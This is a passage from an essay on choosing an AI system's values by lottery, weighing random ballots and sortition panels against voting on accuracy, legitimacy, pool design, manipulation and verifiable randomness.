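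The strongest remaining argument is Saunders's, that a random ballot responds to everyone's opinions without shutting out a minority. This is a reason to prefer such a ballot to a coin toss and, where there is a permanent minority, perhaps to majority rule, but it doesn't show that the result will be good.

### The accuracy objection

Suppose 101 people must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that a majority is right is

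Σ_{k=51}^{101} C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. On average about 61 people are right, and the majority goes wrong only if at least ten more than usual make a mistake. Independent errors rarely pile up like this.

A person drawn at random is right only 60 per cent of the time, however many people are in the draw. The random ballot is more accurate than a coin toss, which is right half the time. This is enough to pass the first part of Estlund's test of accuracy, but the ballot is not the most accurate procedure available.

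| Each person's chance of being right | One person drawn | Majority of 11 people drawn | Majority of all 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

In the last row, people are more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because they share a prejudice. Voting then makes the error nearly certain, while a random ballot still gives the correct minority a 40 per cent chance. The majority's advantage also depends on people judging independently. If 51 of the 101 people copied the same commentator, the majority would be right only as often as the commentator was.

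These figures come from Condorcet's jury theorem. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real votes almost never meet the theorem's usual conditions, although some versions have weaker ones. They add that experts could also use the theorem by voting among themselves.

One advantage of a random ballot is that losers don't have to surrender their moral judgment, because the draw is no evidence that the winner is right. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, by contrast, thought that outvoted citizens should conclude that they had been mistaken about what the community really wanted. Estlund objects that reasonable people may refuse to surrender their moral judgment in this way. But because a random draw is no evidence of who is right, it also gives losers no new reason for confidence in the result.

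### When there is something to be right about

The accuracy objection matters only if there is a correct answer. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) compares different kinds of disagreement among people for whom an AI makes decisions. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, the AI should treat their opinions as evidence and try to find the truth. If Carla wants a skiing holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no truth to find, so the AI should look for a compromise both can accept.

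Moral disagreement could call for an AI to seek either moral truth or mutual acceptance. In Robinson's example, Emma thinks that she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't. An AI seeking moral truth would use their views as evidence about whether the duty exists, while one seeking mutual acceptance would look for a fair settlement between them.

A random ballot makes most sense for settling disagreements that have no correct answer. In a dispute like Carla and Dan's, the majority's 98 per cent accuracy means nothing. If the aim is to find the truth, a random ballot wastes evidence because it ignores every opinion except one.

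Most disputes about an AI system involve both facts and values. Whether a chatbot should discuss methods of suicide depends partly on how such conversations affect vulnerable people, which researchers can study, and partly on how to weigh a user's freedom against the risk of harm. A draw is a poor way to answer the factual question, so its organiser would do better to give participants the best available evidence before they vote.

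Moral questions are harder to classify, and Robinson doubts that the wisdom of crowds extends to them. If moral theory is like physics, a popular vote may produce only "folk morality", just as a vote on physics would produce folk physics. This does not mean that an AI should aim at acceptance instead. None of the compromise methods Robinson considers can guarantee that everyone will accept the result, and methods that aim at truth can also give everyone an equal say.

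Robinson concludes that designers should minimise moral risk, which combines the chance of going morally wrong with how much would be lost as a result. No design avoids this risk, and holding a lottery is itself a moral choice on which people may disagree. By this standard, a random ballot looks better when most people may share a serious error and the draw can be repeated, and worse when a single eccentric winner could do lasting damage.

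### Can a panel speak for everyone else?

A panel recovers much of the accuracy that a single draw loses, as the table shows. Claudio López-Guerra has proposed that a random sample of the population deliberate and then vote. In *Combining Lotteries and Voting*, Saunders (2011) contrasts this with his own proposal, in which everybody votes and one ballot is then drawn at random. López-Guerra limits participation largely because of cost. If his sample had 101 members who were each right 60 per cent of the time, its majority would be right 98 per cent of the time, but people outside the sample would have no vote.

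The best-known case for government by lot is Alexander Guerrero's, which Slater (2025) describes in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*. Guerrero worries that powerful interests can capture elected politicians, because voters cannot follow every issue and a politician who stays in office for years is worth paying to influence. He would replace general parliaments with separate legislatures for subjects such as agriculture or tax. Each would have about 300 members, chosen by lot for three-year terms, with 100 replaced each year. The members would hear from experts. Guerrero expects these bodies to follow public opinion more closely than elected politicians do, and to make better laws.

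Lachlan Umbers replies that wealthy interests could influence the experts instead, and that inexperienced members might be easier to mislead. This is a serious problem for a panel on AI values, because the developer knows the most about what its model can do and panel members may have to rely on the developer's account.

Cristina Lafont's objection would apply even if nobody captured the panel. She argues that people outside it would have to defer blindly to its decisions, and she calls the system a "rule of the minority", even if that minority is a representative sample. A panel that resembles the public at the start may still change its mind after hearing the evidence, and then expect people who never heard it to live with conclusions they still reject.

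Guerrero's partial answer is that most citizens already defer to politicians, but citizens chose those politicians and can remove them. A random ballot avoids one part of Lafont's objection because everybody votes. It strengthens another part, because a panel can publish its reasons, while the person whose ballot is drawn may have none.

Slater thinks a panel chosen by lottery lacks the public's authorisation. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if they would have ordered the same furniture. Similarly, a panel may choose exactly the laws the public would have chosen and still lack the public's permission. Slater connects this to autonomy, which for a group includes being responsible for how its shared life goes.

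He supports the point with an imaginary AI called Landru, which surveys the whole population and drafts better laws than any politician. If all that mattered were good results that match public opinion, Landru should replace Guerrero's legislatures. The same reasoning would let a developer skip the panel and train its system on a model's prediction of what the public wants. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think that people's participation matters, which also supports Lafont's complaint about panels.

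Slater's remedy is for panel members to explain their decisions and for the public to ratify them by vote. A single vote to hand over power would not be enough, because autonomy requires regular participation by people who understand what they are approving. Ireland's assembly on abortion worked somewhat like this, since a referendum followed. A similar vote on a model's constitution would be difficult to organise, because a chatbot's users live all over the world and do not belong to one electorate. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, suggest that the United Nations should commission a global assembly, as the most likely source of legitimacy at that level. That would give the assembly an official mandate, but not the direct public approval Slater proposes.

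### Coercion and reasonable disagreement

Steingrüber and Baum explain why a developer might need public approval. Reasonable people disagree about values, about whether there are correct answers, and about how anyone could find them. The developer therefore cannot justify a restriction by showing that it is right. Democratic methods are meant to provide a political justification instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

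One paper compares randomised procedures with leaving the choice to moral experts. Its main concern is coercion, because an AI system seldom issues commands but can easily stop people from doing what they want. In its example, a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat. If another assistant will buy it, the refusal does not coerce the customer, just as a vegan supermarket does not. The refusal becomes coercive if everyone has to shop through that assistant. The people who set its rules are then responsible, and the AI is only their instrument.

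To defend democratic methods on this basis, Steingrüber and Baum write, their supporters must show four things:

- an AI system's rules can coerce its users;
- this coercion would be unjustified without public approval;
- a democratic procedure can justify it;
- leaving the rules to experts cannot prevent or justify it.

They list sortition, voting and deliberation as procedures that can be democratic if organisers carry them out properly. They do not examine sortition further, but their conditions still have some consequences for lotteries.

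A lottery's result needs more justification when people cannot easily switch to another system. If several developers hold separate draws, which is also easier to defend as fair, a user who dislikes one result can look for a system with different values. If every developer adopts the result of one draw, the losers may have no alternative, and the lottery alone must justify imposing that result on them.

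It is uncertain whether a chance of deciding counts as having a say. In a random ballot among 100 stakeholders, everyone has a chance to decide the result. But if the winner is a vegetarian, the other 99 may find that one stranger has stopped them from buying meat. This is compatible with Saunders's definition of equality, which requires only an equal chance of influence. Someone who thinks a restriction needs the support of many people will not accept this outcome. A panel better meets that standard, especially if it needs a large majority to impose a restriction.

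Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply might agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", too little to guide an AI system. A lottery avoids this because it always produces a complete specification. But that specification includes rules most people never agreed to, so the problem of coercion returns.

Any democratic method also needs rules about who may vote and how much each vote counts, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. Estlund similarly argues, against the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that if disagreement runs deep enough and legitimacy requires a basis to which nobody could reasonably object, then no procedure is legitimate, not even a fair one. A lottery is especially open to this objection, since many people might reasonably think that values are too important to leave to chance. But majority rule faces it too, since permanent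 minorities have good reason to object to it.

According to Steingrüber and Baum, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and constitutional AI all use procedures that are not democratic. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a system, not for choosing them. On this view, a developer could hold a democratic lottery and then use RLHF to train the model on the result.

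The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because a developer that recruits annotators also decides whose values count, even if it regards recruitment as a technical step. Schuster and Kilov's complaint applies well to the hidden lottery in ordinary preference training, since nobody asked the public to approve it. A public draw from a known pool would at least make the choice visible.

### What people say they would accept

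Philosophers can say when people ought to accept a result, but only evidence can show whether they would. Shortly before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, researchers asked 1,000 people in the United States how a powerful AI should get its instructions. The survey described a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker. For each, it asked what the AI should do and how far people would trust it under five arrangements:

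- the company that made it decides;
- its users' own values decide;
- it asks a wide range of people what they prefer;
- it does what its users would do after thinking for a very long time;
- it considers many possible outcomes and picks the one it believes is best for society.

Letting the company decide did very badly, especially when the question was about trust. Following users' values did well for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser. Doing what is best for society did best across the three settings, but almost everyone wants that, and the wording did not specify who would define it. These results are a warning to developers that choose values on their own, but they are weak evidence about the alternatives, and none of the five options involved a lottery.

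People sometimes choose chance when a survey lets them. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports studies that asked people which of two patients should get a kidney both needed. In the first study, 62 people answered 15 questions each and could ask for a coin toss, which they did in 275 of 930 answers (30 per cent). In a second study, 132 people answered 40 questions each, and 26 of them never chose the coin.

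People used the coin for more than breaking ties. In one comparison, the patients differed only in whether they had three or four alcoholic drinks a week. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin toss when it was available. The researchers also fitted several models to the answers of the 106 people in the second study who used the coin at least once. A model in which people toss a coin when the patients seem about equally deserving fitted best for 29 of them. A model in which people do so when both patients seem highly deserving fitted best for another 22.

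McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some people may use chance to avoid a difficult decision, or responsibility for it, which is different from believing that a lottery gives the result authority. Their participants were also deciding between two strangers. Someone who would rather not choose which patient gets a kidney might still object strongly to a randomly selected person choosing the rules for an AI system they use every day.

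Real lotteries can be unpopular when they affect people's own families. Saunders (2008) notes in *The equality of lotteries* that there was considerable public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, used one to allocate school places. He defends such lotteries because they keep out unjust influences, so the outcry doesn't show that this one was unfair. Participants in the experiment on dividing a reward also showed an aversion to lotteries.

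Supporters of random panels are more optimistic. Landemore and colleagues claim that people are more likely to accept recommendations from randomly selected assemblies. They cite Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion but offer no measurements. Irish voters also approved both changes in referendums, so we cannot tell from these examples how much of the acceptance came from trust in the assemblies and how much from trust in the vote.

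None of this research tested how people react to losing a draw over an AI system's values. Researchers could find out by giving participants a chatbot that follows a specification they had voted against. They could tell each group that the specification had been chosen in a different way: by majority vote, by random ballot, by a panel drawn by lot or by the company. If all the groups used the same chatbot, any difference in their willingness to accept it would come from the procedure.

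## Who enters the draw, what the winner may decide, and how chance is proved

Whether losers accept a draw probably depends on choices the organiser makes beforehand. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts these choices into three questions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them).

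A lottery settles only how to aggregate people's values. Someone must still decide who enters and what to ask them, and Baum argues that designers cannot pass these decisions on to the people they consult. Even a vote on who may vote requires that someone has already decided who can take part in it. Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

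### The pool

The simplest pool is the system's users, because the developer already has a list of them. But a system also affects people who never use it. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. The passengers benefit from speed, but the resulting pollution affects everyone else. One study found that a self-driving car's energy use per mile can vary by 13 per cent depending on how engineers program it.

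Political philosophers have two principles for deciding who gets a say. The all-subjected principle includes everyone a decision binds, and the all-affected principle includes everyone it affects. The first might limit the draw for a chatbot's values to its users or to the citizens of a country that adopts it, while the second could include almost everyone alive.

Opening the draw to anyone who turns up is risky. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to be obscene.

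Excluding dangerous people requires a definition of who is dangerous, and Baum points out that ideas about madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time. A minimum age of 15 would exclude about a quarter of humanity. Parents may look after their children's interests, but young people hold different views than older people on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people.

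Future people cannot vote and have no parents in the pool, and most people care less about distant events than about present ones. Animals cannot answer a questionnaire. The usual solution for both groups is a proxy who takes part on their behalf.

A proxy's power in a lottery depends on how many tickets they hold. Suppose 100 living stakeholders hold one ticket each, and the organiser gives a single proxy another 100 tickets on behalf of future generations. That proxy then has a 50 per cent chance of deciding everything, while each living stakeholder has a 0.5 per cent chance. Whoever appoints the proxy has more influence than anyone in the pool. Dividing the proxy's tickets among 100 proxies would spread the power, but somebody would still have to choose the proxies.

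AI systems raise a harder problem if they ever deserve standing, because their owners can copy them. Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude them just because they would outnumber humans, yet including them might give them control. In a random ballot, anyone able to make a million copies of an AI that would vote their way could make their preferred outcome nearly certain.

### Padding the pool

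Gibbard's theorem assumes a fixed list of voters. Random dictatorship gives voters no reason to lie about their preferences, but they can still raise the chance of an outcome they like by recruiting others who support it. If 20 more supporters of C join the 100 stakeholders in the running example, C's chance rises from 20 to 33 per cent (40 out of 120).

| Rule | Result with the original 100 | Result with 20 more supporters of C |
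|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | C wins 20% of the time | C wins 33% of the time |
| Plurality voting | A wins | A wins, by 45 to 40 |
| Averaging honest reports | K wins | K wins |
| Maximal lottery | K wins | K wins |

Under random dictatorship, every recruit raises C's chance of winning, the first to 20.8 per cent. Under plurality voting, the first 24 recruits make no difference, the twenty-fifth creates a tie and the twenty-sixth gives C the win. A lottery is therefore harder to capture completely, but a group always gains by adding even a few supporters. Removing opponents also raises C's chance, which reaches 25 per cent if 20 supporters of A fail to register.

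An organiser can reduce padding of the entry pool by checking identities and drawing from a register that existed before anyone announced the lottery. Inviting people at random from that register also helps, since campaigners can then influence only who accepts. Quotas limit the damage only for the traits they cover.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys ways someone could bias a system that follows society's values. He separates tampering with the system's design from tampering with the society itself.

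| Target | Through the design | Through society |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | count only allies | kill rivals or keep them from taking part |
| Measurement | ask loaded questions | forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | draw group boundaries to suit oneself | – |

In his most extreme case, one country spends its resources on AI research while another spends its own on weapons. The first builds a powerful system that will follow the values of everyone alive. The second then kills the first country's population, so the system adopts the survivors' values. A government could also use a slower method, such as encouraging births in one group and sterilising another.

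Past violence may already have biased any draw that gives everyone alive one ticket. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to future generations and the non-human world, and that they would make up a much larger share of the population if colonisers had not killed so many of them.

Most of this evidence comes from elections and wars, since few AI systems that combine a society's values exist outside research. Baum also defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics, which he considers good. The more immediate danger for a lottery is probably that an organiser will choose, from several defensible pools, the one most likely to produce a winner they like. Outsiders would find this motive hard to prove because the organiser could justify the choice on other grounds.

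### The weights

Giving extra weight to people with more at stake can change which option is most likely to win. If each supporter of C counts three times, C's chance becomes 60/140, or 43 per cent, and C replaces A as the most likely winner. Any multiple above 2.25 would put C ahead. If people reported their own stakes, they would exaggerate, so the organiser would need other evidence, such as how often someone relies on the system.

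Weighting by group again makes the odds depend on where the boundaries are drawn. Suppose all 20 supporters of C live in one region and the other 80 stakeholders in another. If the two regions have equal weight, C's chance is 50 per cent. If the organiser divides the larger region into four and gives all five regions equal weight, C's chance is 20 per cent again. Baum compares this to the United States Senate, where each state has two seats whatever its population.

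Fixed group weights make padding useless within a group. If the smaller region always has 20 per cent of the weight, another 20 supporters of C who move there only halve their neighbours' chances. But people then have an incentive to get their own group recognised, or to move to a region where each vote has more weight.

Random dictatorship is strategyproof whatever the weights, as long as the organiser fixes them before people report their preferences, so requiring strategyproofness does not help the organiser choose them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the right weights can produce, on average, any mixture of the stakeholders' preferred outcomes. An organiser who already knew everyone's views could therefore aim for a particular result without tampering with the draw. The researchers acknowledge that such choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them" and leave open who that should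 be.

### The mandate

A winner with unlimited power could choose a system that helps stalkers find their victims. The organiser can prevent this by barring certain value specifications, guaranteeing some rights whoever wins, or setting harm floors. Each limit moves part of the decision from the draw to the person who wrote the limit.

In the running example, a supporter of a barred specification who wins the draw would choose K, their second choice. The effect on everyone's prospects is large:

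| The organiser bars | Chances of winning | Expected benefit to supporters of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A 45%, B 35%, C 20% | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |
| C | A 45%, B 35%, K 20% | 0.61, 0.51, 0.16 |
| A | K 45%, B 35%, C 20% | 0.36, 0.71, 0.56 |
| A, B and C | K 100% | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

Each person gains when the organiser bars someone else's favourite. Barring all three favourites is best for everyone in this example, but then the draw decides nothing because the organiser has already chosen K.

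Letting stakeholders vote on the limits does not remove the difficulty. If 60 of 100 people prefer the first of two specifications, they can vote to bar the second. The lottery then becomes majority rule, and the other 40 lose the chance it was meant to give them. Requiring a large majority for each limit would protect them but would also let a small minority keep a dangerous specification on the list.

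Limits that the organiser fixes in advance give nobody a new reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a procedure is strategyproof exactly when each person faces a set of possible results that their own report cannot change, and the procedure picks the one they like best. Barring a specification removes it from that set, but the person drawn still does best by naming their true favourite among those left.

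A veto after the draw is much more dangerous than a limit set beforehand. A review board that can reject any winner and order a new draw could keep doing so until a supporter of C won. A limit set beforehand can also take decisions away from the winner if it is worded too broadly. "The system must not help anyone find a private home address" leaves most questions to the winner, but whoever interprets "the system must not cause harm" could end up deciding nearly all of them.

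Baum suggests a hybrid in which an AI system mainly maximises the total happiness of those it affects, and follows society's values only where this would sacrifice little happiness. That would protect against manipulation and cruel majorities. It would also settle in advance one of the questions people disagree about most. Baum accepts that such a standard cannot come from society's combined values, because the standard helps to determine what those values are. He calls this difficulty the "democratic imposition problem", a term he credits to Mahendra Prasad.

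### Reading the winner's values

Suppose the draw picks an environmentalist who drives fast. Baum uses such a driver to show that the way we measure someone's values affects the result. A self-driving car that copies her behaviour will speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy. Either method could be said to capture her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value future gains and losses. The studies found discount rates from −6 per cent, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. Some of this variation reflects what was at stake, but much of it seems to come from how researchers measured the rates.

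Even a single method can give different results on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time in controversial cases.

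Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that people would not recognise the repeats. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted.

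These departures matter more for a single winner than for a large panel, where random departures largely cancel out. If the winner departs from their usual answer 15 per cent of the time, asking each of 1,000 hard questions once would produce about 150 unusual answers. Asking each question five times and taking the most common answer would reduce this to about 27, provided the departures are independent.

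Repetition cannot help when people really change their minds. About half of Keswani and colleagues' participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their earlier answers are the better guide if they were getting tired, but the later ones are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. Another 153 people kept changing how much importance they gave each feature. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

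An organiser could instead aim for what the winner would want after careful thought. This might remove passing moods and simple mistakes. Baum doubts that such reflection always helps, citing the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. The organiser would also have to decide how long the winner should reflect and whether to do so alone or in a group, which can correct a person's errors but can also pressure them into agreement.

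A reasonable compromise might be to collect everyone's answers before the draw, then let the winner revise their own answers within a fixed period, provided they publish reasons for each change. This would show where the winner had changed their mind, but it would also expose them to lobbying.

### When to draw again

People are born, grow up and start using the system after the draw. Gerard Vong's case Stormy Seas, which Le Blevennec examines, concerns what is owed to people who arrive after a lottery. Two sailors fall overboard and the ship has only one buoy. The captain draws lots and one sailor wins, but before the captain throws the buoy, two more sailors fall in.

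Vong reads Broome as saying that the captain should hold an equal draw between the first winner and the two newcomers, because the first loser has already had a chance. But this gives each original sailor a one-in-six chance overall and each newcomer a one-in-three chance, only because the newcomers fell in later. Vong would ignore the first result and give all four an equal chance. Broome objected that this disregards the winner's victory, since a sailor could win draw after draw and still drown by losing the last one.

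Le Blevennec defends a weighted draw, based on a suggestion by Broome, in which the winner inherits the chances that the earlier losers would have had.

| Method | First winner's chance in the second draw | First loser's | Each newcomer's | Overall chance of each original sailor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broome's original account | 33% | 0% | 33% | 17% |
| Vong's fresh draw | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
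| Weighted draw | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Vong replies that the winner is owed rescue, not a particular buoy. If the captain found a better buoy and threw it to the winner, it would be absurd for the winner to demand the worse one. Le Blevennec answers that the winner accepts the swap only because the new buoy is better. A winner who won the better buoy but received the worse one would seem to have a reasonable complaint.

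Suppose 20 people join the pool of 100 after the draw but before the AI system's training begins. Under the weighted method, the original winner has a 100/120 (83 per cent) chance of remaining the winner and each newcomer has a 1/120 chance of replacing them, so everyone's overall chance is 1/120. Le Blevennec adds that a draw with only one claimant should not count, which would stop an organiser from giving a friend a head start by holding a lottery for them alone.

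Redrawing whenever someone arrives would encourage losers to bring in newcomers. If a supporter of A has won and 20 new supporters of C then join, the weighted method gives C a 17 per cent chance in the second draw. A fresh draw among all 120 people would give C a 33 per cent chance, because its original supporters would also get a second chance. Holding new draws on fixed dates would stop people from triggering one, but they would still have an incentive to recruit supporters before each date.

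The comparison with the sailors weakens once the system is in use, because the winner has already had some of the benefit. It may be better to treat each period of, say, three years as a separate good and hold an equal draw for each. The earlier winner would then have no special claim, and newcomers would wait at most three years for a chance. But frequent changes can disrupt people and businesses that rely on how the system behaves.

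None of these methods works if nobody can change the system's values later. People born after the only draw, who could far outnumber those alive today, would have no chance unless proxies entered for them, and someone would have to choose the proxies and decide how many tickets they hold. The organiser could instead limit the winner to decisions that leave later people free to choose for themselves. If even that is impossible, the argument that a lottery gives everyone a chance no longer supports holding one, because most of those affected would be outside the pool.

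### Proving that the draw was random

An organiser who draws in secret can discard a result and try again, and the draw they keep would look no different from an honest one. In the running example, an organiser who wants C and allows up to five secret draws has a 67 per cent chance of getting it.

Sewell (2025), in *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions*, reports from personal experience that most voters strongly dislike random dictatorship, partly because they cannot check whether the choice was random, a worry he considers partly justified. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, met the same problem when it began drawing committees by lot. It needs ten volunteers to help choose its leaders (Thomson, 2023, *Verifiable Random Selection*).

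The solution is to commit to a list before anyone can know the random number. A draw over an AI system's values could work as follows:

1. The organiser closes the pool and publishes a numbered list of entrants, with their weights and the limits on what the winner may choose.
2. If people have already submitted value specifications, the organiser publishes a digital fingerprint of each one. This is a short code computed from the text. Changing the text would change the code, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code.
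3. The organiser names a future public event that will supply the random number, and a formula for turning that number into a place on the list.
4. After the event, anyone can apply the formula and find the winner.
5. The organiser reveals the winner's specification, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

Suppose the list has 100 names with equal weights and the public number has six digits. The formula might divide the number by 100, take the remainder and add 1. If the number is 482,917, the remainder is 17 and the winner is person 18. The range of possible numbers must be large compared with the pool. With 700,000 entrants, a six-digit number would give the first 300,000 people on the list two chances each and everyone else one.

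The organiser must publish the list of entrants before they can see the winning number. Otherwise, they could put a friend in the winning place. They must also announce only one draw, because an organiser who committed to several lists could later pick the one that gave the result they wanted.

Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, advises against any source of randomness that a reasonable person might think the organiser could influence. His suggestions include the winning numbers in a named public lottery and the US Treasury's balance on a named day. He reasons that anyone who rigged a lottery would almost certainly be after the prize money, not control of an IETF committee. This argument is weaker when the draw decides the values of a powerful AI system, because control over those values might be worth more than the prize money.

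Sewell lets the voters supply the randomness. Each voter submits a ranking and a six-digit number. The organiser sorts the ballots by these numbers, adds the numbers together and keeps the last six digits of the total. A public computer program generates a sequence of random-looking numbers from those digits and uses it to pick a voter. Anyone with the ballots and the program can repeat the calculation.

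One secret number is enough to make the total unpredictable. If the other numbers add up to a number ending in 7, and the last voter's number is equally likely to end in any digit, then the total is also equally likely to end in any digit. Sewell's method therefore works as long as at least two voters keep their numbers secret. If all but one reveal theirs, the remaining voter can try different numbers in the program until one makes them the winner.

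The organiser could do the same, because they see every number. They could add one false ballot and try different numbers on it, needing only about five attempts on average to get a supporter of C drawn. Sewell requires a trustworthy organiser who is neither a voter nor a candidate. Using a public event after the list closes avoids relying on the organiser's honesty at this stage, and the two methods could be combined.

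Even a perfect check on the random number proves very little about the rest of the process. If 20 of the names on the list are invented supporters of C, the calculation will still be correct, and C will still win 33 per cent of the time. Publishing real names would help outsiders find false entries but would also expose entrants to threats and bribes. The check also cannot show that the weights were fair, that nobody put pressure on the winner, or that the developer trained the model on the winning specification.
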